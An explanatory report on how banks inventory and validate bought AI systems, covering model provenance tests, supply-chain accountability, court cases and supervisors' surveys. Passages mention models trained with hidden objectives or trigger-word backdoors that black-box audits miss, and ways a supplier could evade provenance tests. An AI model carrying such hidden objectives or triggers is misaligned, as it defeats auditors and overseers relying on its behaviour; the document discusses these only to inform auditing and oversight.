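Even when the parent is on record, the child's licence may omit some of the parent's terms. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, usually from restrictive to permissive. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. A bank's lawyer who read only the child's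 licence could miss restrictions that may still apply.

Documentation also shrinks, with a child's model card about half as long as its parent's on average. About 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. Laufer and colleagues put the share of models that have a card at 67%, while Horwitz and colleagues put it below half.

Family trees also omit connections that don't involve adapting a model's weights. Alibaba released its Qwen1.5 model in several sizes, and Hugging Face lists each as a separate base model. The trees therefore don't connect them, even if they share a flaw because Alibaba trained them on similar data.

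Horwitz and colleagues want to fill the gaps by inference. When they guessed a model's licence from those of other models with the same parent, they were right 85% of the time, compared with 49% when they always guessed the most common licence. Weights give better evidence of parentage, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly, but a customer who uses a model through an API doesn't have its weights. The team also doubts that requiring people to document their models would work, since programmers agree that they should document code and rarely do. That seems right for volunteers on a free platform, but a bank can refuse to buy from a vendor that won't name its base model.

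### How a provenance test works

A provenance test infers a model's parent from its answers. It relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still answers much as its parent does. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a version that requires only the ability to send prompts:

1. The tester collects up to a few thousand short, random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
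2. She sends them to the suspect model and to a candidate parent, and records the first word of each answer.
3. She sends the same prompts to several control models, which have similar abilities to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect.
4. She checks whether the suspect agrees with the candidate significantly more often than with every control.

If *f* is the candidate, *g* the suspect and *T* the number of prompts, their agreement is the share of prompts on which the first words match:

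$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

The tester then compares *μ* with *μ*<sub>c</sub>, the suspect's agreement with a control, using a standard test for two proportions, where *μ̄* is the average of the two:

$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_c}{\sqrt{2\bar{\mu}(1-\bar{\mu})/T}}$$

Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the candidate 52% of the time and with the closest control 40% of the time. Then *z* is about 5.4, well above the 1.64 needed at 5% significance, and the tester concludes that the suspect descends from the candidate. If the figures were 42% and 40%, *z* would be only 0.9 and the test would be inconclusive. The level of agreement needed to infer descent therefore depends on how often unrelated models agree.

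Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the parents they identified were correct, and they found 80–90% of the true parent–child relationships. Using more prompts uncovered more true relationships but also produced more false ones, because a large sample picks up small similarities unrelated to descent. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, fewer than 10% of the identified parents were correct on the more varied of their two collections.

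The method works less well on models as companies deploy them. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, compared it with their own test on 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With each test set to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, the 2025 method recognised 19.4% of the related pairs and their test recognised 87.8%. Much of the difference came from formatting, because many of the suspect models received their prompts in a chat format and many of the source models did not. When every model received plain text, the best of the older methods recognised 82% and their test 90%. The comparison with mixed formats is the relevant one for a bank, because it buys models inside a wrapper.

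Stemma tests whether a suspect model shares a source model's mistakes. The tester gives the source model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that it gets wrong. On each of these, the source model must choose the same wrong answer consistently when the options are reordered, and prefer it by a clear margin. An unrelated model must also seldom choose that answer. The tester then gives the suspect those 40 questions and counts how often it chooses the same wrong answers. The name comes from the method scholars use to work out which manuscripts descend from which, by tracing the variants that copyists passed on.

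The Stemma team also ran the suspect models with system prompts, role-play instructions, retrieved documents and different sampling settings. The test still recognised 93.5% of related pairs, again with 1% false matches. Checking a suspect model took 38 seconds.

### What defeats the tests

Heavy retraining can remove the resemblance that these tests depend on. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the adapter uses far less computing power than the original developer did, which is true of most fine-tuning but not all. The tests can also wrongly link models that do not share a base. Two medical models from unrelated developers, for example, may give similar answers because both learned from medical texts.

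A tester may fail to identify the parents of a merged model, which combines the weights of two or more models. When there are several candidate parents, Nikolić and colleagues' procedure picks the one most similar to the suspect and requires it to beat all the other candidates as well as the controls. If the suspect is a merge of two candidates, neither may beat the other, and the tester would then identify neither as a parent. The same could happen if two candidates are versions of the same base model.

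Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs, so no weights pass from one to the other. Horwitz and colleagues describe distillation and merging as largely unexplored in work that traces lineage through weights. Zhang and colleagues included merged, distilled and quantized models among the 56 they tested, so the high detection rate covers some of these cases. But they counted two models as related if they belonged to the same family, so a match doesn't show which member of the family the product runs on.

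Both teams assume that the supplier isn't trying to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from a well-known public set, and they acknowledge that a supplier could change how its model answers such questions. They also warn against accusing anyone based on a score alone. A bank may also struggle to choose the 40 questions, because the tester needs the probabilities that the source model assigns to each option. She can get these from any open-weight model but often not from a closed one.

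### Cursor's Composer 2

In the best-known recent case, an outsider identified the base model without any of these tests. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, Cursor presented it at launch as a new Cursor model and named no outside base model.

A developer called Fynn intercepted the product's requests and found an identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, further training that rewards good results. VentureBeat reports that Fynn's post drew 2.6 million views and that a Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, confirmed the connection within hours. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss".

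Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on 20 March. Composer 2 therefore had much the same supply chain as the loan assistant, and a customer who listed Cursor as Composer 2's developer would have had the same trouble searching the inventory for Kimi.

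Fynn succeeded because of an apparent oversight. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model, Composer 1.5. VentureBeat reports that Cursor quickly blocked it again, so somebody who looked a little later would probably have learned nothing.

A provenance test might not have settled the matter either. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes Robinson's estimate, from 21 March, that only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base. That is far more retraining than Nikolić and colleagues had in mind. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May, handyai's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) named the same version of Kimi as the base and put Cursor's own training at 85% of the total compute. These figures support Cursor's view that much of the work was its own, but they don't show whether any particular fault in Kimi survived the retraining,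 which a customer would want to know if someone found one.

### What the bank could find out about its loan assistant

The bank's best option is to ask the vendor, which must know which base model it fine-tuned. The bank should ask for the model's name and exact version, who hosts it, and whether the software ever switches between models. It could request the answer as an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. The vendor may not be able to trace the model further back, because some developers don't disclose what their own models depend on. Article 53 of the EU AI Act entitles firms that build on a general-purpose model, such as the vendor, to some documentation from its developer, but this doesn't extend to the vendor's customers, such as the bank.

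Once the vendor has named an open-weight model, the bank can use public records to follow the parent tags and compare the licences at each step. The bank probably won't find the vendor's own fine-tuned version there, because a company selling a product has little reason to upload it.

A test is better for checking the vendor's answer than for finding a base model without a lead. If the vendor names one open-weight model and Stemma finds a match, the bank has good evidence about the model's family, since only about 1% of unrelated pairs match. If the bank instead tried 50 unrelated candidates, it would have about a 40% chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the test missed between 6% and 12% of related pairs in the experiments.

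The assistant's wrapper could also spoil the test. If the bank sends a multiple-choice question about chemistry, the assistant may reply that no loan application is attached. Stemma would count that reply as a mismatch, as it does any reply without a valid choice. The bank would do better to ask the vendor for temporary access to the fine-tuned model itself.

The entry should also record how and when the bank learned the base model's name. "Vendor's written statement, March 2026" is different evidence from "matched by test, March 2026", and neither covers the newer version that the vendor installed in June. If the new version belongs to the same family, repeating the test would probably give another match, and the bank would miss the change.

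## Can one owner and one validator answer for a system built by several firms?

The bank has no say over the base model its loan assistant runs on, even once it knows which model that is. The assistant's inventory entry still lists one owner, the head of personal lending, and one validation, from March. A reader would assume that the owner has to answer for the assistant's mistakes, can get it changed and knows how it works. All of that would be roughly true if her colleagues had built the assistant, as they might build a scorecard. As it is, she has to answer for its mistakes but can't get it changed and doesn't know how it works.

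### Accountability, control and knowledge

Accountability for an outcome means having to explain it to the people it affects and bear the consequences, such as paying a fine or compensation. Control over a component means being able to change it, stop it or reverse a change. Knowledge means understanding how the component works and finding out when it changes. A single "owner" field combines all three, but in the loan example different parties hold them.

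| Party | Answers for a bad recommendation to | Can change | Knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of personal lending | Applicants and the supervisor, on the bank's behalf | The bank's instructions, and whether loan officers use the assistant at all | Which loans the bank made and which borrowers repaid |
| Credit policy team | The bank's management | The lending policy | The rules, but not how the assistant applies them |
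| Validator | The bank's management, for the quality of her tests | Nothing directly, but she can withhold approval | How the assistant did on her test cases |
| Vendor | The bank, under their contract | The fine-tuned weights, its own prompt and filters, the choice of base model | The fine-tuning data and how the parts fit together |
| Cloud company | The vendor | The hosting and serving software | Faults and changes in its own service |
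| Base model's developer | The vendor, if they have a contract | Future versions of the base model | How it trained the base model |

The head of personal lending has most of the accountability, but the vendor has most of the control. Knowledge is more divided, since the vendor knows far more than the bank about the assistant's design, but only the bank knows whether the borrowers the assistant recommended repaid their loans.

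### Can anyone fairly answer for the whole?

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that this scattering is a problem for accountability. In an algorithmic supply chain, several firms each contribute to how a system works, and none of them runs all of it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, explains that most proposals for regulating algorithms assume somebody can control the system's inputs, structure or outputs, and that the law only has to find that party. If responsibility is spread across a chain, there is often nobody whom the law can legitimately hold accountable for the result.

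Cobbe and colleagues add the idea of an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a firm can't see. The bank can see the vendor, but it can see the base model's developer only if the vendor names it. The horizon also limits what the developer can see. If the developer discovers a flaw in its base model, it can warn the vendor, but it may not know that a bank is using the model to assess loans.

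Even perfect visibility might not be enough. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from the way several firms' components interact, even when no firm has made a bad decision. Suppose the vendor's system prompt limits summaries to 200 words, and the bank's instructions require the assistant to cite every lending rule it applied. Both requirements are reasonable, but together they may leave so little room that the assistant omits the applicant's smaller debts.

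Arguably, the firm using a system must answer for it, whoever built it. When a bank uses an assistant built by several firms, an applicant deals only with the bank and has no way to identify the others. The bank also chose the assistant, benefits from it and can stop using it. If accountability required full control, any firm could escape it by buying a system instead of building one. Bank regulators have long taken this view of vendor models, while the EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers.

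Cobbe and colleagues are mostly right about who can prevent a failure, and the reply is mostly right about whom the applicant should be able to complain to. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* combines the two positions by proposing to allocate responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without reducing the responsibility of the firm that uses the system. It is hard to judge how often real supply chains leave nobody able to prevent a failure because, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between the firms in them.

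### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, travellers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. A page on the same website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

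In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

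Rivers decided this without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave him no information about it. He mentioned no supplier in his reasons. This supports the reply to Cobbe and colleagues, since a customer could hold the airline to account without working out who had built each part.

The case is weaker support for holding a firm responsible for every error. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. That was easy to find because the airline could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own fare policy. An employee had also told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which suggests the airline had some control over the answers. Rivers did not have to decide what reasonable care means for a firm whose supplier changes a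 model without telling it. He was also deciding a small claim in a tribunal whose rulings don't bind the courts.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening software, and that all of them turned him down. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

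Workday argued that the federal laws on employment discrimination do not cover a software vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let most of the federal claims go ahead. She agreed that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring, but held that a firm may itself be liable as their agent if they have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

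At the hearing, Judge Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, while the employers using it do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the rejections before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it appeared nobody would be liable. Her example shows a gap in the rule that only the user is accountable. When a claim depends on what a party knew, the user may have a good defence, so the law needs to be able to reach the party that had the knowledge.

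The case has not yet gone to trial. In March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants may bring age claims based on a tool's unequal effects without proving intent (HR Dive, 2026). On 22 June she let claims under California law proceed. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, she rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, because an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that it did and maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

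One claim that survived in June has a parallel in the loan assistant. It alleges that the software screens out people with disabilities or illnesses by using indirect signs such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). If the bank's lending team told its assistant to flag such gaps, the bank would have created that risk with its own instructions, and the vendor might not know about it. To allocate responsibility sensibly, a court would need to know who wrote each part of the wrapper. But Lin's reasoning rests on employment statutes that explicitly mention agents, so it doesn't automatically apply to a vendor of lending software.

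A dispute over evidence in May 2026 illustrates the accountability horizon better than either ruling on liability. The applicants asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests. Attorney–client privilege protected the test results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday didn't have to produce the customers' data because it had no legal right to obtain it from them on demand. Some of the employers had responded to subpoenas by suggesting that the applicants get the data from Workday, and Beeler encouraged everyone to work together to resolve the problem.

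### What a validator can do through an API

If the vendor gives the bank's validator only API access to the assistant, she can send it applications and read its responses. With that access, she can carry out some of the three parts of validation more fully than others.

The validator can do least to assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design makes sense. She can review the bank's instructions, its lending policy and the decision to use a language model for this task. She can also change one fact in an application at a time and see whether the recommendation moves in a sensible direction. But she can't tell from the assistant's answers which loan files the vendor used for fine-tuning. If they came from a lender that rarely accepted self-employed applicants, she would want to know that before choosing her test cases. Unless she wrote those cases herself, she also can't rule out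 that the vendor trained the assistant on them.

Google's *Generative AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions* (2024), written with the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, recommends that regulators give more weight to tests of a model's results. It describes disclosure of model code as "unnecessary and unhelpful" for judging whether documentation is sufficient. Google sells these models to banks, so it has an interest in disclosing little, but it has a point about code. Because fine-tuning is so unpredictable, more access would not give a validator the confidence she gets from reading a scorecard's formula. However, Google also wants documentation to cover what a bank needs to understand a model's "design, theory, and logic", and for a fine-tuned model that must include a description of the training data.

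Outcomes analysis, which compares output with what happened, needs no access to the model's internals. The bank is better placed to do it than the vendor is, because it has the repayment records. It knows nothing about how applicants it refused would have behaved, but that is an old problem with scorecards too. The newer difficulty is timing. A validator might wait 12 months to see which borrowers default. If changes arrive at random, at the 2025 monitoring's rate of 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one within 12 months is

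$$1 - e^{-0.86} \approx 58\%$$

By the time the validator collected results on the recommendations, the model that made them would usually have changed. Pinning the model version should make this less common. The summaries have no later outcome to check them against, so a person has to read the application and judge whether the summary is right.

A bank can monitor a system continuously through an API as long as it keeps the inputs and outputs. The validator can rerun fixed cases, track how often loan officers overrule a recommendation and look for unusual shifts in approvals. She can tell that something changed, but usually not what. If approvals fall in July, the cause might be a new base model, an edit to the vendor's prompt or a different mix of applicants. She can rule out the mix of applicants by rerunning old applications, but she needs the vendor's help to distinguish between the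 other two causes.

### How much do black-box tests miss?

Auditors call this kind of access black-box because the tester sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that serious audits need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and the developer's test results.

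One of their reasons is that a black-box tester finds only the failures that her inputs happen to trigger. In an extreme example, Betley and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a particular word appeared. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. Another reason is that a black-box tester can't study the components separately. If the loan assistant never produces an offensive summary, the model may not be writing any, or a filter may be catching them. In the second case, offensive summaries could start to appear when the vendor replaces the filter.

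An experiment from the following year supports them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Only one team worked under that restriction, so its failure could reflect its methods or bad luck. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, and a vendor could much more easily describe its training data to a bank than hand over the weights.

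*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access. It treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under examination, which documentation alone can't. The same tests also work on any model, whatever is inside it, and carry fewer risks for the supplier. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access. But it goes too far in describing the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if customers receive the same system that the auditor tested, and the supplier of a hosted model can change the model overnight.

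Casper and colleagues set a higher standard than the bank usually needs. They are concerned with audits that could rule out serious dangers, including those an attacker causes deliberately. The validator mainly wants to know how often the assistant omits a debt from an ordinary application, and she can measure that from outside. She needs more access when the failure is too rare to appear in her sample, when somebody may be trying to cause it, or when she has to identify the component responsible. If she can't get that access, she should limit her conclusion to the cases and the version she tested.

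### Three good parts and one bad chain

It might seem more efficient for each firm to validate its own part and pass a certificate to the next. Suppose the loan assistant works in three steps. It retrieves the relevant lending rules, summarises the application and recommends a decision. Each step is right 95% of the time. If errors at the different steps are independent, the chance that all three are right is

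$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

or about 86%. One application in seven contains an error somewhere, though every part passed its own test at 95%. An agent that takes ten such steps would get all of them right only about 60% of the time.

Errors often aren't independent. A badly scanned application might cause errors in all three steps. If the errors always fell on the same applications, all three steps would be right 95% of the time. If they never overlapped, the figure would be 85%, because the three 5% error rates would add up. As long as each step is right 95% of the time inside the product, the figure must lie between those limits, so independence is close to the worst case.

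The bigger danger is that the 95% doesn't survive the move into the product. The general formula, with *A*, *B* and *C* standing for a correct result at each step, is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

The second term is the chance that the assistant, as the bank runs it, summarises correctly when the retrieval was right. The vendor may have tested the summarising step on clean, typed applications without any lending rules attached. If the bank's real inputs reduce the accuracy of the second and third steps to 85%, the chance that all three steps are right is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 69%, and certificates for the separate parts would not reveal this.

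The final recommendation can also be right more often than the individual steps. The assistant may retrieve an irrelevant rule and ignore it, or a loan officer may spot the missing debt. A checking step helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the step it checks. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error and a second model reviews them. If it misses one error in ten, 0.5% of summaries go through with a mistake. If it has the same base model and blind spots as the first model and misses half the errors, 2.5% do. Each model's certificate would look the same in both cases.

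Research on systems of several AI agents has found many failures in how the components work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 records of agents dividing up a task and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped under poor system design, agents failing to coordinate, and weak checking of the result. In one case, an agent that handled a phone app did not tell its supervising agent what form of username the app required. The supervising agent didn't ask, and the login kept failing. In another, the verifying agent checked that a chess program compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

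These systems ran on models that are now outdated, so the frequency of each failure probably no longer applies. The agents also belonged to a single software system, whose designers could read every message. When the parts belong to different firms, a missing piece of information may be harder to trace. The bank therefore has to test the assistant from end to end, on its own applications, even if every supplier has tested its part well. This test measures how often the whole product fails, but to locate the fault, the bank also needs a record of the intermediate steps, such as which rules the software retrieved. The vendor may have to supply that record.

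### What a contract can supply

The bank can get some of the missing knowledge and control through its contracts. The most useful term for an inventory is probably advance notice of changes, because it lets the bank start a review before the new version reaches loan officers. The notice has to be long enough for the bank to run its tests, and a week would be too short if one person had to grade 2,300 answers. Notice works better if the bank can also stay on the old version until it finishes the review, because otherwise the owner knows about the change but can't stop it.

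Contractual rights to test results and audits let a bank learn more about a vendor's system. The ruling on Workday's bias tests shows why a bank should ask for results in the contract. Workday had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias, and Beeler held that this did not oblige it to hand over the tests. The request came from applicants in a lawsuit, and a customer with a contractual right might have obtained them. But a vendor's statement that it tests for bias is poor evidence for a validator who can't see the method, the sample or the figures.

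Workday's terms are a rare public example of what a supplier's contract grants. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) concludes that the ruling on applicants' data depended almost entirely on the wording of the agreement, under which the employer, as the customer, owns all its content. The agreement allows Workday to produce that content under a court order, but this did not amount to control. Because the employer owns the content, it may have to produce the records itself, and the ownership clause gives it no right to Workday's test results.

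CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate access to their own applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias testing, and to agree on the vendor's duties in a lawsuit or an investigation. Duane Morris also recommends warranties, indemnities and audit rights. These are law firms' recommendations to customers, and vendors may not agree to them. A large bank can probably get more from a small vendor than the vendor can get from the developer of the base model.

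That imbalance matters because the bank's contract binds only the vendor. If the vendor promises 30 days' notice of any change to the base model but its supplier promises none, the vendor can't keep its promise unless it can pin the version. Researchers who monitored hosted models in 2025 also found that some suppliers are reluctant to explain changes after the fact. Before relying on a notice clause, the bank should ask what the vendor's contracts with the cloud company and the developer provide.

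An indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, does less than its prominence in negotiations suggests. If an applicant wins a claim, the vendor might repay the bank, up to any limit in the contract and only if the vendor can afford it. The indemnity may also encourage the vendor to be careful. But the bank still has to answer to the applicant and the supervisor, and the owner learns nothing new about the assistant.

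The head of personal lending can reasonably answer for the assistant without controlling each component, provided that she can take it out of use. She is then accountable for deciding to keep relying on it, given what the validator found and what the vendor disclosed. To be able to withdraw it, she needs a contract that lets the bank suspend the service at short notice, and enough trained staff to assess applications without it. If she has to wait for the vendor's permission, or if the lending department can no longer work without the assistant, the bank has made her the owner without giving her the authority she needs.

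## What have supervisors and surveys found in banks' inventories?

The loan assistant is an invented example, so it can't show how common its problems are. Few outsiders can check, because banks don't publish their inventories and supervisors keep the results of individual examinations confidential. The public evidence consists of regulators' summaries, which name no banks and rarely give numbers, and surveys in which firms describe themselves. The banks covered usually have a list of their AI, but there are problems with what the list leaves out and what its entries contain.

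### Lists that may be incomplete

In mid-2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks, reviewed how a selection of them managed AI. It published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) and followed them with guidelines in October 2026. The banks "mostly" kept a formal inventory of where they used AI. MAS considers an inventory important because it helps a bank keep each system within its approved purpose, country and conditions. To find their AI, some banks had staff formally declare what they used, and some built portals to help classify it. In some cases the model risk department made the final decision on whether something counted as AI.

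This account is fairly favourable, partly because MAS set out to collect good practices that other firms could copy. It is therefore a poor guide to how common bad practice is. The banks were also at an early stage with generative AI and used it mainly to help their own staff, so few would have had anything like the loan assistant to enter in their inventories.

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, was more critical in the same month. Its *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence* (2024) draws on discussions with the institutions it supervises and on its first on-site reviews of their AI. Many institutions found it hard to make sure that their inventories were complete. FINMA says this is because different parts of an institution develop and use AI without much central control, and because anyone can use AI since generative AI arrived. An employee who pastes a loan application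 into a public chatbot has started a new use of AI, and the people who build or buy the bank's software may not know about it.

FINMA uses "observed" to report weaknesses and "assessed" to describe what its staff checked. For example, it assessed whether institutions with many or significant AI applications had a central inventory with risk ratings, but it didn't report how many did. These checks are good evidence of what FINMA expects, but they don't show what banks have. FINMA gives no figures for the weaknesses either, and writes "some", "many" or "only a few" instead.

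In a separate survey between late November 2024 and mid-January 2025, FINMA (2025) asked about 400 Swiss financial institutions about their AI. Around half used AI or were developing their first applications, and 91% of those using it had generative AI. On average, respondents reported about five applications in use and nine in development, so their lists would nearly triple if they launched all nine. The average of five is probably too low, since FINMA had just found that many institutions had trouble counting their applications.

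### Disagreements about what to list

Some gaps are deliberate. FINMA observed that some institutions defined AI narrowly to concentrate on risks they thought were larger or new, but it objects that older techniques can present similar risks. MAS found considerable ambiguity even among banks that used a widely accepted definition, such as the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. That definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes a great deal of ordinary software. Most of the Singapore banks extended their existing definition of a model.

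The PRA's principles give British banks a common definition of a model, which covers qualitative output, but banks still disagree about how to apply it. On 9 October 2025, 17 months after the principles took effect, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) hosted a non-attributable discussion among senior heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies. The participants were debating whether qualitative output and agents' behaviour belonged in the definition. Simple aids such as grammar correction might fall outside it. Other AI systems fell partly within the model risk team's remit, so it was unclear who should own and monitor them.

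The participants also discussed firms' incentives to classify something as a model or to avoid doing so. Anything classified as a model needs an inventory entry, an owner, validation and regular monitoring, and firms reported that complying with the PRA's principles had already required significantly more staff. A department that wants to launch an assistant quickly therefore has a reason to classify it as a productivity tool instead.

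Oliver Wyman sells advice on model risk, so it would presumably benefit if banks accepted its summary's conclusion that the gaps in inventories and monitoring need "a coordinated effort". It didn't report how many of the ten banks had each problem. Still, the disagreement over definitions matches what the Swiss and Singaporean supervisors found, and banks have little to gain from inventing it. Because of this disagreement, two banks with identical software can have different inventories that are both correct under their own definitions.

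### AI inside bought products

FINMA found that institutions sometimes had difficulty determining whether an application they had bought contained AI, or which data and methods it used. A bank has to know that an application contains AI before it can list that AI in its inventory or identify the base model. For example, if nobody at the bank realises that a new release of its document software now summarises contracts with a language model, the bank won't ask the vendor which model it is.

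The best figures on bought AI come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run every two years. Foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases in the 2024 edition, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The 118 firms that took part named embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Tech Monitor reported that 46% of firms only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed to understand it completely, and that understanding was weakest at firms that relied on third-party systems.

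The regulators published the next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all reported AI | 33% | 39% |
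| Third-party share of AI that firms rate as highly material | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all reported AI that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |

Generative AI made up 56% of the systems reported in 2026. This category differs slightly from the foundation models reported in 2024, but most generative products are built on a foundation model, so the trend is still clear enough.

The third row has attracted the most attention. Third parties supplied 39% of all systems but 53% of the highly material ones, so a bought system was more likely to be highly material than one built in-house. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

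$$\frac{0.53/0.39}{0.47/0.61} \approx 1.8$$

The same calculation for 2024 gives about 1.1, so there was hardly any difference then. The share of systems rated highly material fell for both groups, from about 17% to 10% for bought systems and from about 16% to 5% for in-house ones. Firms may simply have added many minor in-house tools to their inventories, rather than handed their most important decisions to vendors. Still, vendors almost certainly supply more highly material systems than before, because the total number of such systems rose, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

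Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had developed themselves, and that 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. The most common difficulty in governing AI, selected by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management principles to vendors' models. The FCA spoke to around 140 financial firms in 2025 and, MLex (2026) reports, concluded that firms find it a "challenge" to assess whether AI run by a supplier fits their own risk framework.

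These percentages describe large users of AI better than typical firms. The ten firms that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems. Firms also chose whether to take part, and Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, was still encouraging them to respond shortly before the survey closed on 31 July. The regulators cautioned that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years.

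Another weakness is that firms can report only the AI they know about, so gaps in their inventories carry over into the survey. If a firm lists 100 systems, 39 of them from vendors, and has overlooked another 20 inside products it bought, its true third-party share is 59 out of 120, or 49%. AI is probably easier to overlook in a product the firm bought than in one it built, so the 39% is more likely to be too low than too high.

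### Entries that contradict the bank's own rules

The best evidence on what inventory entries contain comes from the PRA, because its staff had access to firms' documents. In 2025 it reviewed how firms governed AI and machine learning, and in October it presented its thinking at two meetings for chief risk officers, which 21 firms attended. *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), the published slides, describes cases where a firm's inventory didn't follow its own policy on risk tiers. For example, a policy might require at least a medium complexity rating for every AI model, while the inventory rated such models as low. The PRA also found inaccurate or missing information in inventories, which left firms with an incomplete view of their total model risk.

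The PRA could find these errors without settling what counts as AI, because the firms had broken their own rules. However, it didn't say how many firms or entries were involved. The 21 firms were the audience for the findings, but the PRA didn't say whether they were also the firms it had reviewed. Comparing an inventory with a policy can also reveal only wrong entries, not missing ones.

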